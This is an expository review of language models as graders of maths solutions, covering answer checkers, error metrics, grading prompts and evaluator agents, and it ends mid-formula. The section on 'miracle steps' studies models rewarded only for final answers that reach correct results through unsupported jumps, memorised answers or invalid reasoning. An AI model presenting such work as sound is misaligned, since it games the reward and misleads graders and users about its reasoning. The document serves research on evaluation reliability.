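# Language models as graders of multi-step maths solutions: how they check the work and which errors they miss

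## What a model grader is asked to do and how its mistakes are counted

A model grader is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, that receives a maths problem with a worked solution and returns a verdict on the solution. The person or model that wrote the solution is called the solver. Papers also call the grader a judge, a verifier or an evaluator. Researchers use graders to score models on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), and teachers can use them to mark homework. Developers also use them to pick the best of several attempts at a problem, and to supply the reward when they train a new model by trial and error. Much of the appeal of graders is that they save human labour. Checking 200 model-written solutions step by step for *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for testing graders, took more than 500 hours of human work.

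### Three questions about one solution

*Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) splits the ambiguous question "Is this solution right?" into three that the grader answers separately: is the final answer correct, is every step valid, and which step is the first to fail? The grader answers the last question with a step number, counting from zero, or −1 if no step fails.

Their controlled test uses linear equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. Step 0 copies the equation. Step 1 subtracts 2x from both sides, leaving 2x + 7 = −5. Step 2 should subtract 7 from both sides to get 2x = −12. Three versions of the solution differ at this step, and the right-hand columns show what an ideal grader returns for each.

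| Version | Step 2 | Step 3 | Final answer correct? | Every step valid? | First failing step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2x = −12 | x = −6 | yes | yes | −1 |
| Wrong | 2x = −10 | x = −5 | no | no | 2 |
| Wrong in a step, right at the end | 2x = −10 | x = −6 | yes | no | 2 |

The solution in the bottom row has a correct final answer but contains a faulty step. A grader that checks only the final answer is right, on its own terms, to pass it, but a grader that checks the steps should fail it. Such solutions are common, at least on hard problems. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts looked for the earliest error in 3,400 solutions written by the open models of the time. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a faulty step when the problems were from grade school, and 51.8% did when they were from Omni-MATH, a collection of Olympiad-level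 problems.

The middle row raises a different difficulty, because x = −5 follows correctly from 2x = −10 but rests on an earlier error. Pandit and colleagues count every such step as a mistake, and a single mistake fails the whole solution. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues avoid the issue by asking only for the earliest error, because later steps may be good algebra applied to a wrong number.

Which step is the earliest error depends on what counts as an error. In *ProcessBench*, a missing justification counts only if it affects the validity of the solution. *LeanPRM* (2026), a project that trains graders to check proofs, labels the first step that lacks a justification, so its grader should flag an error earlier when a step is true but unproved. The project's researchers suspect that this explains most of their grader's shortfall on *ProcessBench*, though they have not tested this directly. *AdvancedMathBench*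 (2026) records the first fatal error, which invalidates the proof, separately from any recoverable errors, which a good grader should mention but which need not invalidate it. A grader can therefore lose marks on one benchmark for behaviour that another rewards. Human experts also disagree about errors. The *ProcessBench* team discarded about 30% of its solutions because the annotators could not agree, and among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that it kept, the first three annotators were unanimous on only 47.8%.

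Many proof problems have no final answer, so the grader cannot be asked whether the answer is correct. Instead, it often gives the proof a grade from 0 to 7, the scale used at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes four of these grades: 7 for a complete and rigorous proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for a mostly wrong attempt with some relevant results, and 0 for a worthless one. The human experts in that study could also use the grades in between.

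### What the grader gets to see

Sometimes the grader gets only the problem and the solution to be graded. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls this the Blind setting. The grader then has to work out what a correct solution would look like.

A reference answer, x = −6 in the example, makes the grader's job much smaller. The grader only has to find the solver's final answer and decide whether it means the same thing as the reference. This takes little mathematics but still some understanding. Luong and colleagues point out that "all real numbers except −4" should match a reference answer written as a union of two intervals. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of 664 exam questions, used GPT-5 as the grader, gave it the reference answer and allowed it to answer only "correct" or "incorrect". On about 70,000 attempts where a simple rule-based program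 could also extract the final answer, GPT-5 and the program agreed 99.31% of the time.

A reference solution is a full, correct solution that the grader can compare with the solver's work. It shows one way to solve the problem, and the solver may have used another.

A marking scheme says which parts of a solution earn or lose points. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) include one for a 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad problem about a polynomial that must have a nonreal root. It gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for a counting argument, 2 for deducing that two neighbouring coefficients are zero, and 2 for proving the lemma that finishes the proof. A solution with a flawed lemma can get at most 5 points, and one that only states theorems gets none. A language model wrote the paper's marking schemes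 from the reference solutions, and the team's experts judged roughly 85% of them reasonable and of high quality.

Ma and colleagues compare four settings for grading proofs: no extra material, the reference solution alone, the marking scheme alone, and both together. Ospanov and colleagues call the last setting Full. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, supplies a reference solution and a general description of the grades, but no marking scheme for the particular problem. Two published scores for the same model can differ because of the material supplied, even if the instructions are worded the same way.

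### False acceptance and false rejection

A grader makes a false acceptance when it passes a flawed solution and a false rejection when it fails a sound one. For a grader asked about every step, passing the bottom row of the table is a false acceptance and failing the top row is a false rejection.

Most papers use the terms "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but they don't agree on which is which. Grayzel calls it a false positive when the grader passes a proof that humans failed. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, report high false negative rates for small models, meaning that the models accept too many flawed proofs. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) defines its "positive" class as the incorrect solutions, so a false positive there is a sound solution that the grader flagged. The meanings of precision and recall, two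 standard measures based on these terms, change with the definitions, so readers need to check them before comparing error rates across papers.

### Scores for pass-or-fail verdicts

The obvious measure is agreement, the share of solutions on which the grader and human experts give the same verdict, but a useless grader can score well on it. Humans had failed most of the 200 proofs that Grayzel sampled from a larger benchmark, so a rule that fails every proof without reading it agrees with them 71.5% of the time. Grayzel therefore also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance and gives that rule a score of 0.

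The other remedy is to look at sound and flawed solutions separately. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) defines the two rates for whole proofs. The true positive rate is the share of sound proofs that the grader accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of flawed proofs that it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the ordinary average of the two, and Balanced F1 is their harmonic mean:

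Balanced F1 = (2 × true positive rate × true negative rate) ÷ (true positive rate + true negative rate)

If a grader accepts 95% of sound solutions and rejects 40% of flawed ones, its balanced accuracy is (95 + 40) ÷ 2 = 67.5%. Its Balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the two rates, is (2 × 0.95 × 0.40) ÷ 1.35, or about 56%. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower rate, so a grader with very unequal rates scores much lower on Balanced F1 than on balanced accuracy. A grader that accepts everything still has a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as a coin toss, but its Balanced F1 is zero. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct came close to this when Pandit and colleagues asked it to name the first failing step. It scored 49.44 on balanced accuracy and 2.50 on Balanced F1, which is possible only if one of the two rates is almost zero.

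The same grader's agreement with the experts depends on the mix of sound and flawed solutions. With 900 sound solutions and 100 flawed ones, it agrees with the experts on 89.5% of them. If the numbers are reversed, agreement drops to 45.5%, and only 95 of the 635 solutions it passes are sound. Its true positive and true negative rates are the same in both cases. How far to trust a "pass" depends on those rates and on the proportion of solutions that are flawed.

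A few details of usage cause confusion:

- Ordinary F1 combines precision and recall, and its value depends on which class a paper calls positive. Balanced accuracy and Balanced F1 come out the same either way. *ProcessBench* calls its balanced measure simply "F1", and Pandit and colleagues added the word "Balanced" to keep the two apart.
- In first-error localisation, the task of naming the step where a solution first goes wrong, a flawed solution counts as caught only if the grader names the exact step. Scores on this task run lower than scores for a plain verdict, and 50% is a demanding mark, since a blind guess among nine or ten steps would rarely hit the right one.
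- Turning 0 to 7 grades into pass or fail needs a cut-off. Naik and colleagues accept only a 7 in their main results, and Grayzel accepts a 6 as well. A grader that passes a proof worth 6 has made a false acceptance by one rule and no mistake by the other.

Naik and colleagues also measure self-consistency, which is how often a grader gives the same verdict all three times it grades the same proof. Self-consistency alone doesn't measure accuracy, since a grader that always answers "correct" is perfectly self-consistent.

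### Scores for grades from 0 to 7

Quadratic weighted kappa suits grades better than exact agreement because it treats giving a 6 to a proof worth 7 as a much smaller mistake than giving it a 0. In the version that Ospanov and colleagues use, the penalty for each miss is the squared gap between the two grades divided by 49, the square of the largest possible gap. A one-point miss has a penalty of about 0.02, a three-point miss nine times that, and a seven-point miss 1. Kappa is one minus the ratio of the total penalty to the total expected if the two sets of grades were unrelated but each marker still gave every grade as often as before. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and worse-than-chance agreement gives a negative value. A grader that gives every proof a 3 also gets 0, even if 3 is close to the experts' average.

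Experts do not reach a kappa of 1 either. The two who marked the proofs for Ospanov and colleagues had a kappa of 0.76, so a model that scored about 0.76 on those proofs would agree with an expert as well as a second expert does. The two experts gave identical grades 58% of the time and came within a point of each other 85% of the time. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), a study of essay marking, notes that kappa can be misleadingly high or low when most of the grades bunch together. Studies therefore often report simpler figures next to it, such as the average size of the grader's errors, the share of grades within one point, and the bias, which is the grader's average grade minus the experts'. A positive bias means that the grader is too generous.

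### History: from trained verifiers to prompted models

Researchers trained the early graders specifically for the job. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had a model write 100 attempts at each of several thousand grade-school problems, labelled each attempt only by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the label. This verifier ranked 100 attempts at each new problem and returned the top one, which helped about as much as making the solver 30 times larger. The team knew that their method labelled some solutions correct despite flawed reasoning. Ranking more than about 400 attempts made results worse, apparently because the larger pool included solutions that the verifier wrongly scored highly. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, replaced answer labels with 800,000 human labels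 on individual steps, and stopped labelling each solution at its first mistake. The grader they trained on these labels picked out a correct answer for 78.2% of a set of competition problems and clearly beat a grader trained on final answers.

In the same year researchers began to prompt general models for a verdict. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 judged chat replies well but maths poorly. It called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials, which fell to 6 when it was prompted to reason step by step and to 3 when it was given a reference answer. Some of the failures were on elementary problems that GPT-4 could solve when asked separately, but the solution it was grading had misled it. By the end of 2024, *ProcessBench* had found that general models prompted to criticise each step located first errors on the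 harder problems better than existing graders trained on step labels. It also found that o1-mini, a model built for long reasoning, did better than GPT-4o.

### Four views on how far to trust a grader

Some researchers would check only the final answer, because comparing it with a known result leaves very little room for grading error. Others would have a model grade the whole solution, as Luong and colleagues do with a proof grader whose marks correlate well with those of human experts. Sceptics think model graders accept too much flawed work, and can cite *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs on which Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs and human experts passed 67.7%. Others would use computation or formal proof wherever possible. *LeanPRM*, for example, labels each step by whether its translation into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, passes the checker.

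## The case for checking only the final answer

A program can compare a final answer with a reference answer using little compute and without reading the rest of the solution, and it gives the same verdict every time. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of the mistakes that automatic checkers make. They say answer-checking is popular because it takes few resources, doesn't need human labels and is widely believed to be hard to game. Most open reasoning models now learn from rewards based on final-answer checks.

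Markers also agree much more often about final answers than about reasoning. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicists marked most of the solutions, and two language models marked all of them by debating each other. On the solutions the physicists marked, the physicists and the models agreed about the final answer 95.6% of the time, but about whether the solution contained an error only 79.3% of the time. When both named a first faulty step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time.

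The final answer is also good evidence about the reasoning behind it. On these physics solutions, a rule that fails a solution only when its final answer is wrong has a balanced accuracy of 88.8% at detecting an error anywhere in the work. Of the 107 flawed solutions, it catches the 83 that end with a wrong answer and misses the 24 that end with a correct one. It never fails a sound solution. Yeadon and colleagues also asked eight language models to look for errors without a reference answer, and the best of them, Claude Fable 5, reached 84.4%. The rule has an advantage in this comparison because it uses the correct answer, which the models didn't have, but a benchmark already includes that answer.

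### From a boxed answer to a verdict

Suppose the reference answer is −6 and the solver ends with `\boxed{x = -6.}`, using the LaTeX command that most instructions specify. A program finds the box and copies its contents. This step can go wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which changing only the extraction method moved scores on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

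Next, the program normalises the notation by removing differences that don't affect the meaning, such as spaces, full stops and formatting commands. A thorough program also drops the "x =", which leaves −6 for both answers.

A final-answer checker compares the model's answer with the reference answer. One checker that Xin (2026) tested in *Where the Verifier Fails* makes up to three attempts to match them. It looks for identical text, then for two numbers within 0.01% of each other, and finally uses SymPy, a computer algebra library that can recognise that n(n + 1)/2 equals n²/2 + n/2. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter checker. It tries to read the answer as the kind of object the question calls for, such as a number, a set or an interval, and does not pass the answer if any stage fails.

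A language model can judge answers that rule-based checkers can't handle. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) includes a prompt for a model that sees only the answers a SymPy-based program has marked incorrect, and decides whether a competent mathematician would accept each one as having the same content as the reference answer. Such prompts are meant to keep the model from working on the problem itself. For example, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) included the instruction "Do not solve the question by yourself" in their prompt for *Hybrid Reinforcement*.

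Luong and colleagues use a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to extract the final answer from each solution and compare it with the correct one. They instruct it to "actively try to prove they are the same before concluding they are different", and to fail any solution without a clear final answer. They compared its grades with those of human experts on 800 solutions to Olympiad problems. It passed 1 of the 275 wrong answers and failed 8 of the 525 correct ones.

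Benchmark designers can make the comparison easier still by changing the question. Luong and colleagues adapted an Olympiad problem that asks for all integers m with a certain property, where the answer is "all powers of 2 and all odd numbers". Their version asks how many such integers there are from 2 to 2,000, and the answer, 1,009, is easy to check and hard to guess. Where a problem asked whether a number with some property exists, which a solver could guess correctly half the time, they ask for the smallest such number.

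### Correct answers that the rules reject

Rule-based checkers fail mostly by rejecting correct answers. Tao and colleagues compared three of them with OpenAI's reasoning model o3. One is Math-Verify, a widely used library, and the other two come with verl, a toolkit for training models.

| Reference answer | Solver's answer | Strictest program | Math-Verify | verl's math_verify | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
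| f(x) = 2x | The same formula in a box | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | The same pairs, each in its own box | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| 10 to 14, then −2 to 2 | The same ten numbers in two boxes, with −2 to 2 first | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| f(x) = ax + b, with conditions on a and b | f(n) = cn + d, with matching conditions | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| A long list of triples | Only some of the triples | fail | fail | fail | pass |

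The solver is right in every row except the bottom one, where o3 wrongly accepted the answer. The strictest program marked the formula in the top row wrong only because it was in a box. A different mismatch arises when the solver boxes f(x) = 2x and the reference answer is 2x, because the program has to compare an equation with an expression. The correct answers that Wang and colleagues' checker misjudged include one in the form of an equation and one to a two-part question. In the two-part question, the solver boxed the correct maximum and then the points where it occurs, and the checker read only the last box.

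How often this happens depends heavily on the problems. Tao and colleagues tested the three programs on 750 solutions to problems whose answers are hard to check. The programs accepted 10.1%, 38.6% and 68.4% of the correct answers, and none accepted more than 1.6% of the wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accept an average of 86% to 93% of correct answers on more ordinary maths problems.

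Many of the rejections have nothing to do with mathematics. Xin rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning, so any rejection was the checker's mistake. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them used the same library, Math-Verify, with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. With the default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. Math-Verify could accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop. Real solvers don't produce these variants at the same rates, so the figures are not error rates for any benchmark. But two accuracy scores for the same model may differ because of the checker, and Xin notes that papers almost never report the checker's settings.

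Rules occasionally cause false acceptances too. For example, a tolerance of 0.01% accepts 10,001 when the reference answer is 10,000. In Xin's test, the three-stage checker with this tolerance rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference answer was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more. This fault would never appear on the AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

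### Symbolic checkers against model judges

Wang and colleagues ran their strict checker and a small model judge, with 8 billion parameters, on the same 400 responses. Both accepted 217 and both rejected 124. In the other 59 cases, the judge accepted the response and the checker rejected it. These counts don't show which was right, because the same pattern would appear if the judge accepted wrong answers or if the checker rejected correct ones.

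In a second comparison, on different responses, GPT-5.5, a far stronger judge, graded 997 responses. It accepted 127 that the checker rejected and rejected one that the checker accepted. One of the researchers then examined a sample of the 127 without seeing either verdict, and could decide 34 cases. In 18 the response was correct and the checker had failed to read or match it, and in 6 the reference answer was defective. The other 10 were false acceptances by GPT-5.5. In eight of those, the response stopped in the middle of the argument without a final answer, and GPT-5.5 gave credit for the reasoning so far.

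Wang and colleagues conclude that the checker and the judge "err in opposite directions". From their sample, they estimate that the checker rejected a correct answer or relied on a defective reference in about 8.7% of the responses, and that the judge, GPT-5.5, wrongly accepted about 4.0%. By these estimates, the judge was more accurate, although the researchers did not look for mistakes that both had made. They still used the symbolic checker for their main results because its rules can be inspected and because credit for unfinished work would have distorted their experiments, some of which encouraged long partial solutions.

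The two methods could be combined by having a program send the judge only responses that contain a boxed answer. This would remove eight of GPT-5.5's ten mistakes in the sample and lose at most one correct response. The choice of checker matters less when the answers are simple. GPT-5.5 and the symbolic checker disagreed on 126 of 698 responses to problems with answers in many forms, but on only 2 of 299 responses to AIME problems.

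Other studies find the same tendency. Gupta and Joshi report that, on 500 problems from MATH, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. But a model that returns a score can err in either direction, depending on the pass mark its user sets. When Tao and colleagues raised the pass mark for AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores maths solutions, from 1 to 7, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 46.4% to 18.1%, and the share of correct answers it accepted fell from 91.7% to 62.4%.

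No method of comparison can make up for a wrong reference answer. Wang and colleagues list ten defective reference answers in their set of 354 problems. Some are garbled text, and one gives 4,884 where the correct answer is 49,894. Yeadon and colleagues reviewed 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of very hard questions, and judged 16 of the reference answers wrong or physically meaningless.

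### Right answers from invalid work

Checking only the final answer passes solutions that reach the correct answer by invalid reasoning, even when the reference answer is right and the comparison is accurate. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how this happens in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model by rewarding only correct final answers, then gave it four attempts at each of 170 problems from four standard sets. Four annotators read the solutions and sorted those with a correct answer but invalid reasoning into six kinds.

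| What went wrong | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| The solver skips a condition | Divides by x without checking that x is not 0; the solution happens to be x = 2 | 34 |
| The numbers coincide | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| The solver guesses a pattern from small cases | Tries n = 1, 2 and 3 and concludes that n² + n is always even | 21 |
| The solver jumps to the right value (a "miracle step") | After some confused working, writes x = 1003 without deriving it | 21 |
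| The solver makes an unproved assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, as the one with the largest area turns out to be | 18 |
| The error does not affect the answer | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

The bottom row also covers pairs of errors that cancel out. The format of a question can make it more likely that a wrong solution reaches the correct answer by coincidence. Some competition problems ask for m + n, where m/n is a probability in lowest terms. A solver who gets 9/20 when the correct probability is 7/22 still gives the correct answer, 29.

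Some solutions contain a miracle step, a jump to the correct answer that the preceding work doesn't support. In one, the model set up a wrong equation, solved it to get x = −827, and on the next line wrote x = 73, which was correct. To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of invalid work. The researchers suspect that the model memorised many of the answers during its initial training, but acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation.

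The annotators labelled 403 of this model's solutions that had the right answer, and they found flaws in 152 (38%). Flaws were more common on harder problems. In the combined labels for this model and a second version, which learned from marking schemes, 14% of right answers to MATH problems came from flawed work, compared with 53% for OlympiadBench. *ProcessBench* reports a similar rise from grade-school to Olympiad problems.

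Larger models also reach right answers through flawed work, though it is hard to say how often. Mang and colleagues picked 32 problems on which all of the small model's right answers had come from flawed work, and gave them to four leading models of 2025. The work was flawed for 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are not typical, because the team chose problems that tend to provoke the fault. The annotators also found o4-mini's solutions very terse, and missing steps may have raised its count of flawed solutions.

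*Right Is Not Enough* reports a higher rate on problems mostly sampled at random from competitions. Graduate students in mathematics read 117 solutions with right answers by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two models that had also learned from final answers. They judged the reasoning sound in 49.6% of them, and in none of the 13 solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. They applied a strict standard, under which any logical gap made a solution unsound.

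Luong and colleagues discuss a solution by o3 that has this kind of gap. The problem asks for every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. o3 tried functions of the form ax + b, found g(x) = 5x, and declared it the only solution. The answer is correct, but o3 never ruled out functions of any other form, which is the hard part of the problem. A competition marker would give this solution little or no credit, though an answer-checker would give it full credit.

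### Where the answer is enough

Many of these flaws make no difference to someone who only wants the result. The physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected best support this reply. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained an error. Eight of those errors were in reasoning that the solver abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in arithmetic or algebra too small to change the answer. Only two solutions had no valid argument for their conclusion. In one of them, about the effect of a mute on a violin, the model said that a quantity goes down because the amplitude falls, but the question was about the resonance frequency, which happens to fall as well.

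On this count, about 16% of the right answers came with an error somewhere and about 1% were lucky. The drop from the 50% in *Right Is Not Enough* does not necessarily mean that newer models reason more soundly. The subject is different, and Yeadon and colleagues count a missing proof as an error only if something false follows from it. The o3 solution claims without proof that 5x is the only possibility, but the claim is true, so under their rule the missing proof is not an error.

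The case for checking only the final answer is strongest for a benchmark that measures how often a model gets the right result, if the reference answers are correct and hard to guess. It is weaker when people read the score as a measure of reasoning. In tests by Luong and colleagues, Grok 4 beat GPT-5 on Olympiad problems with short answers, by 73.1% to 65.6%. When human experts marked proofs, GPT-5 scored higher, with 59.0% against 46.7% on the easier set and 20.0% against 18.6% on the harder one. The reversal is only suggestive because the proof problems were different from the short-answer ones, but rankings by final answers evidently don't always carry over to proofs.

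The case for checking only the final answer is also weaker when a model gets many attempts and needs only one right answer, because each attempt is another chance to get there by luck. Mang and colleagues gave a model trained with rewards for right final answers up to 1,024 attempts at each problem from the 2024 AIME. It produced at least one right answer with sound work on 26.7% of the problems, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share with at least one right answer, whether or not the work was sound, was 31.2 percentage points higher. Rewarding only the final answer in training has a related weakness, because it reinforces lucky routes as much as sound ones.

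Checking only the final answer does not work at all for some purposes. A teacher who marks homework usually wants to know which step a student got wrong, and a student who guessed the pattern needs to be told so even if the guess was right. Many proof problems have no final answer to check, and a person who brings a new problem to a model has no reference answer. They can sometimes test the result directly, for instance by substituting x = −6 back into the equation, but otherwise a person or a program has to read the working.

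## The case for letting a model grade the whole solution

A model that reads the working can grade proofs, which a program that checks only the final answer can't, and it is faster and cheaper than a human expert. Supporters of model grading also argue that checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. Finding two factors of 8,051 by hand takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Similarly, the writer of a proof has to think of every step, while the grader only has to decide whether each step follows from what came before. Supporters conclude that a capable model with good instructions can do most of the marking.

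The solver's own confidence is a poor substitute for a grader. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026), four small open models (7 to 15 billion parameters) stated their confidence after each step of a solution. Their average confidence in the first wrong step was between 95.3% and 99.9%. Larger models may be better at noticing their mistakes.

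### The parts of a grading prompt

Theron used a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, to find those wrong steps. The prompt is short enough to go through in full.

| Part of the prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The grader is marking a student's step-by-step solution | Makes the task marking, not solving |
| The problem, a reference solution and the correct answer | Saves the grader from having to solve the problem |
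| The student's numbered steps, without the confidence figures | Gives the grader a number to report and hides how sure the solver was |
| Find the earliest step that contains an error | Limits the verdict to one place in the solution |
| Errors include arithmetic mistakes, wrong operations or formulas, misread quantities, unjustified or false assumptions, and steps that don't follow | Defines what counts as an error |
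| Valid reasoning from an earlier wrong result is not an error | Keeps the grader from blaming a later step |
| A valid method that differs from the reference solution is not an error | Keeps the grader from using the reference solution as a script |
| Ignore style | Keeps clumsy but correct work from failing |
| Reply only with a step number, or −1 for no error, and a one-sentence explanation | Lets a program read the verdict and a person check it |

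The rule about earlier wrong results can help the grader find the earliest error, which is the only one it reports. Suppose a solver working on 4x + 7 = 2x − 5 writes 2x = −10 and then x = −5. A grader given the correct answer, −6, might mark x = −5 as the error, when the real mistake is 2x = −10. Under this rule, it has to look further back, because x = −5 does follow from 2x = −10.

The rule about other methods prevents a different false alarm. Suppose the reference solution starts by subtracting 2x from both sides, and the solver starts by adding 5, which gives 4x + 12 = 2x. This line appears nowhere in the reference solution, but it is valid and also leads to x = −6.

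The definition of an error is less precise. An unjustified assumption counts as an error, but Theron doesn't specify how much justification a step needs, and human markers disagree about this.

Theron tested the prompt on 200 solutions from *ProcessBench*, half of them flawed. The grader identified the exact faulty step in 85 of the 100 flawed solutions, was off by one step in another 9, and passed 97 of the 100 sound ones. This gives a Balanced F1 of about 91%. The solutions came from the benchmark's two easier sets, so the result doesn't cover Olympiad-level work.

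Theron also marked 30 of the small models' solutions by hand without seeing the grader's verdicts, and agreed with it on the exact step in 28. All 30 had wrong final answers, though, which makes the grader's job easier, because a grader that has the correct answer can tell that there must be an error somewhere. In the main experiment, the grader also reported errors in 231 solutions with correct final answers, but the hand check included none of these.

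### Open, quote-then-check and points-based instructions

Prompts that ask for a grade leave more to the grader's judgement, and they differ in how much structure they impose.

An open instruction lets the grader choose its own method. In the simplest prompt that Ma and colleagues tested, the grader gets the problem and the proof, looks for errors and unclear reasoning, and gives a grade from 0 to 7. On the general scale provided, a 3 or 4 means partial progress with significant errors. The prompt includes no marking scheme, so the grader has to judge for itself how much progress an unfinished proof makes.

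With a quote-then-check instruction, the grader copies out a claim before judging it. The final-answer grader that Luong and colleagues built copies out both answers before comparing them. A grader can do the same for every step of a solution. For the faulty step above, it would copy 2x + 7 = −5 and 2x = −10, subtract 7 from both sides of the first equation, and find that the result should be 2x = −12. A person can then look up the line that the verdict refers to. Copying helps less when the solver has left something out, because there is no line to quote.

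A points-based instruction gives the grader a marking scheme for the problem. In the version Ma and colleagues chose for their best grader, mathematical validity takes priority over the marking scheme, which takes priority over the reference solution. If a proof takes another route, the grader looks for the equivalent item in the scheme and awards its points. It gives no credit for claims without adequate justification. If two items in the scheme fill the same logical gap, it counts only the one worth more points. It then reports a grade, an explanation of how the points add up, and a list of specific errors. A stricter version, which made the grader follow the scheme as written, worked better for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, but not for o3.

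Luong and colleagues combine a general standard with guidelines for each problem. Their proof grader also sees a reference solution and can give only a 7, 6, 1 or 0. A proof earns a 1 only if it makes progress mentioned in that problem's guidelines. Reasoning models often try an approach, abandon it and start again, so one rule gives full marks to a complete and correct proof even if it follows failed attempts. Another rule warns the grader about solutions that only "pretend" to be correct. These are a real danger, but the rule gives no method for detecting them.

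### Evaluator agents

An evaluator agent is a grader that works inside a larger system, often with tools such as Python. Its verdict determines what the solver does next.

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaApollo*, built a system in which a solver writes a solution, another agent condenses it, and an evaluator checks the condensed version. The evaluator works in turns:

1. It reads the problem and the solution and reasons about them.
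2. It runs a piece of Python code, looks up the documentation of a Python library, or writes its report.
3. If it used a tool, it reads the result and corrects its reasoning where the two disagree. It can then take another turn.
4. Its report gives the main reason for the verdict and ends with a boxed 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect.

For the equation above, the evaluator could use Python to substitute x = −5 into both sides. This gives −13 on the left and −15 on the right, so the answer is wrong. The same test can't detect a faulty step in a solution that ends with x = −6, because both sides then equal −17. To catch that error, the evaluator has to test the intermediate equations as well.

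Zhou and colleagues run the evaluator five times and take the majority verdict. The solver then sees its earlier solutions with their verdicts and tries again, for up to 10 rounds. This improved the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model on competition problems from 16.5% to 21.1%. The gain comes from the whole loop, so it is only indirect evidence that the evaluator is accurate. The evaluator also misses any flaw that the other agent dropped when condensing the solution. Because the solver is told that a 1 means the earlier solution was correct, a false acceptance misleads it in every later round that includes that solution.

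Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-PólyaMath*, have their evaluator check the work while the solver is still producing it. The solver first makes a plan, typically of 6 to 10 steps, each with its own goal. After each step it labels its claims as computed by code, easy to verify or hard to verify, and the evaluator adjusts its scrutiny to the label. Each step then has to pass two tests:

- The Goal Gate compares what the step was supposed to achieve with what it achieved. If the goal was to find every function with some property, and the solver showed only that 5x has it, the step fails even if every line is valid.
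- The Logic Gate tests whether the reasoning in the step is correct.

The evaluator can accept the step, challenge it, send the solver back to an earlier step, or propose a new plan. The solver can defend a challenged step or revise it, and the evaluator gives a new verdict after each reply. If they still disagree after a fixed number of rounds, a supervising agent intervenes. Once every step has passed, the supervisor can also review the whole solution for inconsistencies between steps, which a step-by-step check can miss.

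The full system scored 93.75% on 12 very hard competition problems, while GPT-5.5, the best of the systems Wu and colleagues compared it with, scored 80.21%. Performance fell when they removed key components. As with *AlphaApollo*, these scores measure the system's final solutions, not the evaluator's verdicts.

False alarms in such a system can make a solver abandon good work. Theron's main experiment cut off solutions just after a wrong step, inserted a note that put confidence in the work so far at 10%, and let the model continue. The model was told to re-examine its work whenever that figure was below 50%. Llama-3.1-8B reached the correct answer 32.5% of the time with this note, up from 16.6% with a note that put confidence at 95%. But when the work so far was sound, the 10% note lowered its success rate from 76.2% to 53.4%.

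So a correct flag gains 15.9 percentage points and a false alarm loses 22.8. If p is the share of flags that are correct, the average gain per flag is

15.9p − 22.8(1 − p),

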